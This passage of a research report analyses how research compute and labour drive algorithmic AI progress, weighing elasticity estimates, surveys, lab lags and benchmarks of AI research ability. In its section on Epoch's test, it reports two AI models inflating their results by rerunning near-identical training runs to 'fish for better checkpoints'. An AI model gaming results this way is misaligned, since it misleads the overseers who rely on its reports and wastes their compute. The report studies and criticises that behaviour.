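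Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the estimates if it were off by the same factor everywhere. Multiplying every figure for research compute by 28 moves the line up without changing its slope, and the regression also allows for permanent differences between labs. The estimates would be wrong if the ratio changed over time, which is quite possible because OpenAI grew from a small non-profit into the company it was in 2024.

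The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the model assumes that every lab runs the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, where it cancels out, so the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices among labs with the same training compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore isn't based on any independent data about how many experiments labs ran. This version explains 98% of the variation, but that fit is also less impressive than it looks.

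The results of their other checks are as follows:

| Sample or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

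Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements. Even within the first version, the finding that compute and labour are substitutes depends on how chips are priced. The other inputs are rough too. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

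A more serious problem is that the method doesn't measure algorithmic progress. It assumes that labs bought more compute because compute got cheaper, but they also did so because investors gave them more money and because scaling laws led them to expect that larger models would be worth the cost. Prices fell and spending rose over the same decade, so a regression on four companies can easily attribute to falling prices an increase that had these other causes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include both Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

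The choice between the two versions still matters for compute-poor labs. In the second version, research depends on research compute divided by training compute, so a lab with a tenth of its rival's research and training compute improves its methods just as fast. This holds even under strong complementarity, which is usually taken to mean that a shortage of compute will hold research back. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI could run about 1.3 times as many near-frontier experiments as Z.ai, despite spending about 24 times as much on research compute. Z.ai would be at a disadvantage only if it tried to develop methods for models as large as OpenAI's.

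In the first version, by contrast, a lab with a tenth of the compute is slower even though compute and labour are good substitutes. If the two inputs have equal weights, it works at 46% of the speed of the lab with more compute, and would need 2.5 times as many researchers to match it.

### Exponents from polls and guesses

Forecasters can't infer the compute exponent from purchases, so they have mostly asked people or guessed. Greenblatt guesses that a lab with the same human researchers but a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.43. Greenblatt's calculation uses 0.5, which gives a slowdown of 2.2 times. Greenblatt cites 0.43 as the exponent implied by survey numbers behind the AI 2027 scenario.

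The numbers come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which drew on two informal polls of researchers, one on Slack and one on Twitter. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the answers because they thought the respondents' work needed less compute than work at a leading lab. The table converts each answer to an exponent.

| Who | Change in compute | Speed of research | Implied exponent |
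|---|---|---|---|
| 6 AI safety researchers on Slack | 10 times more | 1.18× (median) | 0.07 |
| 6 AI safety researchers on Slack | 10 times less | 0.6× (median) | 0.22 |
| 185 respondents on Twitter | 10 times more | 1.2× to 2× (median range) | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, after adjustment | 10 times less | 0.4× | 0.40 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, extrapolated | 30 times less | 0.22× | 0.45 |
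| Greenblatt | 5 times less | 0.5× | 0.43 |

The raw answers imply exponents of 0.3 or lower. The figures above 0.4 rest on the judgement that researchers at leading labs depend more on compute, which is plausible but which neither poll measured. The six people on Slack also disagreed a lot. For a tenth of the compute, their answers ranged from a fifth of their present speed to no slowdown.

Their median answers suggest that losing compute would hurt more than gaining it would help, as one would expect if compute and labour are complements. They might answer differently if they had a year to adapt, because a researcher who suddenly had ten times as many chips would at first continue projects designed for fewer.

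The agreement between Greenblatt and AI 2027 is weak confirmation, because Greenblatt had looked at the AI 2027 numbers. The AI Futures Project has since built a new model in which ten times the compute for experiments gives about 2.5 times the research effort, an exponent of 0.40. It bases this estimate on interviews and surveys. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

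In their larger survey, Gelles and colleagues asked what had happened to respondents' projects but not how much faster research would go with more compute, so the results can't be used to estimate an exponent. Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers. When asked about the field as a whole, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, the highest figure for any factor, and 40% expected it to drive the next decade's.

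Two-thirds of survey respondents worked at universities, where people tend to choose projects that suit the compute they have. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey, reports that heavy users of compute were more likely to make it their first priority for extra money. Even a preference for hiring people wouldn't mean that compute has a low exponent, since researchers might just add more per dollar at current prices.

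### What budgets imply

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a way to estimate the exponents on compute and labour from a lab's spending. Suppose a lab spends $80 million on research compute and $20 million on research labour, and the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of progress. Adding 1% more compute costs $0.8 million, and adding 1% more labour costs $0.2 million, so the extra compute must add four times as much progress. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the exponents equal the inputs' shares of the budget, 0.8 for compute and 0.2 for labour.

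The paper cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If the rest was compute, the exponent on compute in research effort would be about 0.67. The exponent for research speed is lower if extra effort brings diminishing returns. For example, it would be 0.5 if λ, the exponent on research effort, were 0.75.

This only weakly supports the higher guesses. The salary share covers the cost of final runs as well as research. The method also assumes that labs spend their money well. If they don't, the budget shares show only what the labs believe about compute, as the paper acknowledges. A lab might also buy chips early because it expects a shortage or will need them later to serve customers.

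The paper suggests a cheap way to improve on these estimates by asking managers at AI labs how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If a manager thought that doubling compute would make progress 1.4 times as fast, the implied exponent would be about 0.5. The answers about doubling both would show whether research effort has diminishing returns. Managers would still be guessing, but about research at their own labs rather than research that needs far fewer chips. A randomised experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed would be better but more expensive.

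### If compute alone drove progress

Some models leave labour out altogether. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends only on existing efficiency and on compute for experiments:

improvement per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of experimental compute, not the number of experiments, and β equals 1 − φ in the earlier formula. The model forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, if the growth rate of R&D compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projections for its compute, the model forecasts a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

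Whitfill and colleagues say they left out labour because compute is plausibly the main bottleneck and because omitting labour makes the model simpler. In their empirical test, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that time horizons rose with training compute at about the same rate in both. This is evidence about how a bigger training run affects a model, but it doesn't bear on the choice to leave out labour because the test didn't measure how running more experiments affects research.

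Historical totals also can't separate the effect of compute from that of staff. Chip supplies have grown about 3.3-fold a year and staff at leading labs two- to threefold, so a model that attributes all the progress to either one fits the past reasonably well. Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix that adding labour to their model makes no difference if growth in labour and compute slows down together. Including labour would matter a lot, though, when comparing two labs with similar staff and very different compute.

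Their model also implies that such labs' efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of their experimental compute, regardless of how much compute they have. Suppose Small Lab always has a tenth of Big Lab's compute, but both labs' compute triples every year. Their methods eventually improve equally fast, even though progress depends only on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in research inputs at roughly 1. If λ/β is 1, Small Lab's methods would eventually be a tenth as efficient as Big Lab's.

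### What a tenfold gap should do

The simplest test of these exponents is whether compute-poor labs have fallen behind as fast as the exponents imply. Suppose Big Lab and Small Lab start with equally efficient methods and equally good staff, but Small Lab has a tenth of the research compute. With an exponent of 0.5, Small Lab's research is 10^0.5 = 3.2 times slower. If Big Lab's efficiency triples every year, Small Lab's grows by a factor of 3^(1/3.2), or about 1.4. After two years, Big Lab's methods are 9 times as efficient as at the start and Small Lab's are twice as efficient, so Big Lab's methods are 4.5 times as efficient as Small Lab's.

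Comparing this with real labs requires converting it to months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year. With a threefold annual gain in efficiency, the leader's effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At that pace, 4.5-fold growth takes about seven months, so Small Lab's lag should increase by about seven months in two years, even if its training compute grows as fast as Big Lab's.

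| Compute exponent | Small Lab's yearly gain in efficiency | Gap in efficiency after two years | Added lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4× | 1.6× | 2 months |
| 0.2 | 2.0× | 2.3× | 4 months |
| 0.4 | 1.5× | 3.8× | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 4.5× | 7 months |
| 1 | 1.1× | 7.2× | 9 months |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with no clear increase, so the lag has not grown by anything like the amounts in the lower rows. An exponent of 0.5 would have added about ten months over three years. This calculation favors the theory by assuming only a tenfold gap in research compute. Z.ai had a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's research compute, which at the same exponent would have made its research almost five times slower.

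One explanation is that the exponent is low. An exponent of 0.1 would have added only about three months in three years, which would be hard to detect because the measured lag ranges from 4 to 14 months across models. Even 0.2 might be hard to rule out.

Copying is another, since it can keep the lag steady whatever the exponent, and the compute-poor labs certainly did some of it.

Better researchers could also make up for scarce compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, about twice the effect of a tenfold compute gap at an exponent of 0.5. DeepSeek could in principle offset its lack of chips with a good enough team. However, the eight people compared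 the best and median researchers within one company. The average difference between two successful labs is probably much smaller, and American labs pay more.

The calculation also leaves out diminishing returns, so it overstates how fast the gap between the labs should grow. If φ is below 1, the lab with the less efficient methods has easier improvements left to find. With an exponent of 0.5, φ at 0, and both labs' research inputs growing at the same rate, the gap after two years is 2.5-fold instead of 4.5-fold, and it levels off at 3.2-fold. The lag then stops growing even if neither lab copies the other. Labs that had been in this position for some years before 2023 would show a steady lag throughout the period for which we have data.

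Under this explanation, compute-poor labs should have methods about three times less efficient than the leaders'. DeepSeek doesn't fit this prediction well. V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the efficiency trend, and R1 roughly matched an open OpenAI model that used slightly more training compute. Diminishing returns may help explain why the lag is steady, but explaining why DeepSeek's methods looked so good requires copying, unusually good researchers or a low exponent.

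The lag data can't separate those three. The data count against an exponent of 0.5 only if nothing else makes up for the missing compute, and copying clearly makes up for some of it. A change in how easily labs can copy would be more informative. If the leading American labs kept their best models private and stopped methods from leaking, the lag should start to grow if copying had kept it steady, and stay about the same if compute hardly affects research speed.

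## What carries over when AI does the research

The estimates of the compute exponent so far assume that a lab's staff stays the same when its compute changes. That is reasonable for human researchers, since a lab that loses half its chips still has its staff. But AI researchers run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so a lab with a tenth of the compute can run only a tenth as many experiments and a tenth as many researchers.

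Labs have already begun to make this change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout the development of new models, and Anthropic says humans make less than 10% of directional decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models that write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The paper found no data on how much labs spend on such inference.

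### When compute also pays for the researchers

Greenblatt has estimated how much a cut in compute would slow a fully automated lab. The calculation has four steps:

1. Research speed is proportional to experimental compute to the power 0.5, multiplied by the speed of the researchers to the power 0.5.
2. Extra researchers help less than faster ones, because they have to divide up the work. Greenblatt assumes that 100 times as many researchers are worth the same as researchers who are 10 times as fast. The exponent on their number is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
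3. Losing compute reduces experiments and researchers in the same proportion, so the exponents add up to 0.75.
4. With 5 times less compute, research is 5^0.75 = 3.3 times slower.

Greenblatt rounds this up to 3.5 because he expects experiments to matter more once labour is plentiful, and he expects a shortage of compute to make the AI researchers somewhat slower too. With human staff, the same formula gives a slowdown of 2.2. For a tenfold gap in compute, the slowdown is 5.6 with AI researchers and 3.2 with human ones.

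The inputs are guesses, so it helps to vary them:

| Assumption | Exponent for experiments | Exponent for number of AI researchers | Slowdown with 5× less compute | Slowdown with 10× less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.3× | 5.6× |
| Extra researchers add nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 2.2× | 3.2× |
| Extra researchers are as good as faster ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5× | 10× |
| Experiments matter more, labour less | 0.67 | 0.17 | 3.8× | 6.8× |
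| Experiments matter little, labour a lot | 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.4× | 3.5× |
| Experiments matter little, labour as in Greenblatt's estimate | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.8× | 2.2× |

The last two rows matter most for interpreting the record of real labs. A compute exponent of 0.1 could explain why Chinese labs haven't fallen further behind. With human staff, a lab with a tenth of the compute would work only 1.26 times slower. But if experiments contribute so little, labour presumably contributes most of the rest, and an automated lab's labour also depends on compute. A tenth of the compute would then make the lab 2.2 to 3.5 times slower. Evidence that compute hardly matters today is therefore weak evidence that it won't matter once AI does the research.

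The second row could be closer to the truth than Greenblatt's. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that progress may be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. If that limit is low, a lab with more compute gains little from running more of them.

All the rows depend on the assumption that the AIs doing research at both labs are equally good. This is doubtful, because a lab with less compute may have to use a weaker model.

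### Do experiments cap the speed of progress?

Automation could give a lab far more labour without giving it more chips for experiments. Epoch AI has argued that the extra labour would soon stop helping, citing an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, a takeoff driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

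In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson reconstructs and disputes this argument. With compute and labour weighted equally, an elasticity of about 0.7 limits research to about 6 times its current speed, however many AI researchers a lab has and however clever they are. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible, because brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, since a washing-machine factory has no good equivalent of a smaller experiment.

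Davidson also objects that estimates like the one from manufacturing measure what happens when firms hire more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He notes that these estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an abundant input. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days. He adds that as algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given ability, and that progress needs only one route that avoids the bottleneck, such as better scaffolding (the software around a model) or better training data.

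These are good reasons to distrust the limit of 6, though they don't establish a better number. Davidson puts the elasticity at roughly 0.83 to 1, based partly on intuition about how fast research could go, and gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI labs fall on opposite sides of Davidson's elasticity range, so they don't settle what the elasticity is.

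Researchers at leading labs have also disagreed about the limit. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former lab employees to imagine their company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and that guesses for the speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. With Greenblatt's discount for parallel work, the copies amount to about 164 times as much labour, so these guesses imply a labour exponent between 0.14 and 0.59. The scenario also included extra compute to run the copies, so the interviews don't cover the trade-off between researchers and experiments.

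A thought experiment about a company with slow staff supports the higher guesses. Three companies have the same total amount of chip time:

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800, of median quality | 4,000, typical of a growing lab | 200,000, as good as the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

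The automated company stands for a lab whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve much less in its week than the normal company in its year. If the normal company could match that week's progress in about a month, then losing staff time and quality has reduced the slow company's progress by a factor of about 10. Gaining staff time and quality should then increase the automated company's progress by a similar factor, unless today's balance of staff and chips happens to be special.

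The comparison may exaggerate the effect because today's labs have adapted to the staff and chips they have. The slow company would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary pretraining run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its experiments and designed shorter training runs. It would probably still be slower than the normal company, but by less than people would intuitively expect.

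The dispute is about how fast automated research could go, not how far ahead a rich lab would be. In the next table, Big Lab's speed with human staff is 1, and compute and labour have equal weights. Automation then gives Big Lab 1,000 times as much effective labour. Small Lab has a tenth of Big Lab's compute. It has as many human staff as Big Lab before automation, but a tenth as many AI researchers afterwards. Under Greenblatt's discount, those AI researchers provide 316 times as much effective labour as Big Lab's human staff.

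| Elasticity of substitution | Big Lab's maximum speed | Big Lab's speed with AI staff | Small Lab's speed with AI staff | Big Lab's advantage with human staff | Big Lab's advantage with AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 4.1× | 9.5× |
| 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 1.3 | 3.6× | 8.1× |
| 1 | no limit | 32 | 5.6 | 3.2× | 5.6× |

A tighter bottleneck slows both labs but increases Big Lab's advantage. Once labour is abundant, speed depends almost entirely on the number of experiments, and Big Lab can run ten times as many. If experiments will limit progress, as Epoch AI expects, then compute should matter more in a race between automated labs. If Davidson is right, both labs go faster and the gap in speed is smaller, though still larger than with human staff.

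Big Lab's advantage shrinks if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments. Both labs can run the same number if Small Lab's final runs are also a tenth the size of Big Lab's, so Big Lab's advantage then comes only from having more AI researchers. It falls to 1.8 times with an elasticity of 1, and to 1.09 times with an elasticity of 0.71. Small Lab would still be improving methods for smaller models, though, and those models might be worse researchers.

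Davidson doubts that experiments need to be so close in size to final runs. Over the past ten years, final training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

### If better methods make better researchers

An elasticity describes how a lab's inputs combine at one moment. It leaves out the feedback loop in which better methods produce more capable AI models, which are better at finding further improvements. Some models of this loop don't assume a constant elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids choosing a formula for how people, AI and experiments combine, because nobody knows the right one. It focuses only on how much research effort currently rises when AI gets slightly better.

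The paper finds that progress in AI capabilities would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch's index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after the best Claude model had gained about 16 points. That is 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4), and according to the paper even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On this estimate, progress does not yet accelerate by itself, but the feedback from AI to research has been getting stronger. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill had also found that returns to more research labour were too low for self-sustaining acceleration when they held compute fixed and gave it an exponent of about two-thirds, which cut those returns about threefold.

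Whether the loop becomes self-sustaining matters a great deal for labs with less compute. A lab that falls behind has easier improvements left to find, which helps it keep up, but when AI does the research, that lab also has worse researchers. Suppose each lab's yearly improvement is proportional to its efficiency raised to the power φ, where φ now includes the effect of better AI researchers. The loop is self-sustaining if φ is above 1. Big Lab and Small Lab start with equally efficient methods, and each keeps its compute fixed and copies nothing. At first, Big Lab's efficiency grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, and Small Lab's grows at 1/5.6 of that rate, as in Greenblatt's estimate.

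| φ | Gap in efficiency after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 3.1× | 4.2× |
| 1 | 2.5× | 6.1× | 15× |
| 1.2 | 2.8× | 12× | 117× |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart with real data after one year, but they differ greatly after three. A steady lag in the past is compatible with any of them, because people did nearly all the research in that period. The last row shouldn't be extrapolated much further, since efficiency can't improve without limit.

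### AI researchers in late 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best measurement of how well AI systems use experimental compute. To test judgement separately from coding, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt at one of the eight research problems, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model, could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used the same coding agent and compute budget.

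A model's score is its compute multiplier. If the best human attempt on a task needed 20 hours of chip time to reach some result and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results rose much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no clear acceleration. Recent models have mostly got better at reaching a good result quickly, which is useful to a lab that is short of chips. They have also got better at using additional compute. After 30 hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. If that holds for larger budgets, AI models that are better at research make extra compute more valuable, which helps the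 labs that have it.

There are several reasons not to apply the 2.3 to a whole lab:

- Each task had a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.
- The multiplier measures time saved on a single chip. Working twice as fast on one chip isn't the same as needing half as many chips, because a longer sequence of experiments gives more chances to learn from results.
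- None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so this may say more about 40-hour tasks than about AI.

The tasks also came with the problem already chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, tests part of the ability to choose problems by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Models did worse than human researchers on its 92 comparisons. But the benchmark's answers are a weak standard, because the people who set them had agreed no more than chance would predict before they discussed their judgements with one another.

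Epoch AI's test required more originality. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

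Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An automated lab whose researchers did this would waste compute and fill its records with false discoveries. A larger budget might make the problem worse by allowing more repeats.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, seemed to have memorised the human paper, but they didn't fully match its result either. So coming up with ideas is not the only thing that limits AI models doing research. The test covered one invention and gave both models the same budget, so it doesn't show whether ten times the compute would have helped.

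Together, the two tests suggest that the best AI systems are already good at choosing experiments towards a clear goal but poor at inventing methods that people would want to adopt. Choosing experiments well already helps a lab get more out of its compute. Epoch's result is a reason to doubt that the models of autumn 2026 could replace a lab's researchers, though newer models have come out since the test.

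### Would better judgement close a compute gap?

In the simplest calculation, a lab with a tenth of its rival's experimental compute but 2.3 times the judgement is behind by a factor of only 4.3. But if both labs use Opus 5.5, both get 2.3 times as much from their experiments, and the gap remains tenfold.

The gap in research speed could also widen. Suppose Small Lab's AI researchers are seven months behind Big Lab's, the average lag of Chinese models. If judgement doubles every three months, Big Lab gets about five times as much from each experiment. A tenfold gap in chips then becomes a 50-fold gap in effective experimental compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, Big Lab's research is about 13 times as fast as Small Lab's, compared with 5.6 times if both labs had the same models.

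The factor of 5 is a rough illustration because the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months, which would make the factor anywhere from 17 to 3. A lab that lags seven months in general ability may also lag more or less in research judgement. Still, a lag that seemed small when people did the research would be a much bigger disadvantage if models did it.

Compute-poor labs can avoid some of this by using a rival's model for their research. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, so even a small lab could afford a lot of this labour at retail prices. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 40 hours of experiments cost $100, so most of the $282 went to AI labour. A lab that owns the model pays only what it costs to run, which is presumably less than the retail price. Companies can also refuse to sell to rivals, and Anthropic already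 doesn't sell Claude in China.

More thinking can partly replace experiments, which might help a lab whose experiments are unusually expensive. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval includes no gain. The extra thinking also used compute, and the total cost rose by 53%, so it was not good value at those prices.

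### What present labs can't tell us

DeepSeek, with perhaps a few per cent of OpenAI's chips, could still hire excellent people. Its results show what a strong human team can do with little compute. They are poor evidence about a lab whose number of AI researchers depends on its compute, because no lab has yet worked that way for long. The comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limitation.

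Comparisons of released models can also miss the models that matter most, because a lab can use a new model for its own research months before it sells access, or never sell access at all. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Outsiders who compare released models could see a steady lag between two labs while the gap between the models they use for research grows.

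Keeping models private also makes copying harder, because it prevents distillation and may hide the fact that a new method works. Staff who change labs might spread less knowledge if AI systems make most of the discoveries and few people understand the details. But capable AI systems could reconstruct a method from a brief description much faster than a human team could. It is hard to predict whether copying will become harder or easier overall, and copying has been one of the main explanations for why labs with less compute have kept up.

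The inputs will also go far outside the range anyone has measured. Davidson notes that many estimates of substitution come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could multiply a lab's labour a thousandfold. Real labs have differed by much more than twofold in research compute (Z.ai and OpenAI by about 24 times), but none has had that much labour. A curve that fits both labs today could be badly wrong for either after automation.

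Some of the present evidence should still apply when AI does the research. A method that helps a small model can fail in a large one, whether a human or an AI proposed it. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2. Better researchers could choose the smallest informative test, but they can't get useful results from a model too weak to show the effect. Chinchilla and the early failures of DeepSeek's reasoning training come from research done by humans, but similar cases seem likely when AI does the research.

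AI systems that do research may be able to predict more results without running the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the error that noise makes unavoidable. These were small experiments with earlier results to learn from, so forecasting whether a method will work at 1,000 times the scale is probably harder.

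Training runs also take time. If a test needs a month of training before its result is clear, Big Lab can run ten such tests at once, but it has to wait a month before it can use the results to plan the next ones. This delay limits what a rich lab gains from its extra chips, and it will matter more when AI researchers can analyse a result in minutes.

### Measurements that labs could make

Using AI systems as researchers makes the ideal experiment from the start of this report much more practical, because anyone with access to a model can run forty identical copies of an AI research team, while nobody can find forty identical human labs. Epoch could split the forty copies into four groups of ten, give each copy 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 GPU-hours depending on its group, and compare the methods they found. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the chip time would cost about $360,000. The experiment would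 directly measure how compute affects algorithmic discovery, though only for that model and at those budgets.

A lab could randomly cut some teams' experimental compute and other teams' allowance for running AI researchers. If halving experimental compute made research 29% slower and halving the AI allowance made it 16% slower, the results would match Greenblatt's exponents of 0.5 and 0.25. Cutting both for a third group would show how much one can replace the other. A single team's progress is hard to measure, so the lab would need many teams or a long trial. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour.

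Companies could also publish more of the data they already have. OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records would be far more useful if they included each model's training compute and the lab's research compute at the time. Separate figures for human staff, experiments and AI researchers would show how quickly a lab was shifting its research from human researchers to AI.

Anthropic may soon have relevant data. In the same essay, Amodei said that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. When the wait ends, the lab starts using a better model for this research on a known date, while its stock of chips hardly changes. Comparing progress in the weeks before and after that date would give some idea of how much a better model speeds up research with compute roughly fixed. Two weeks is short compared with most research projects,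 and staff might save their most promising work for the new model, which would exaggerate the effect. Giving the model to randomly chosen teams first would reduce the problem, as long as they didn't share it or its results with the others.
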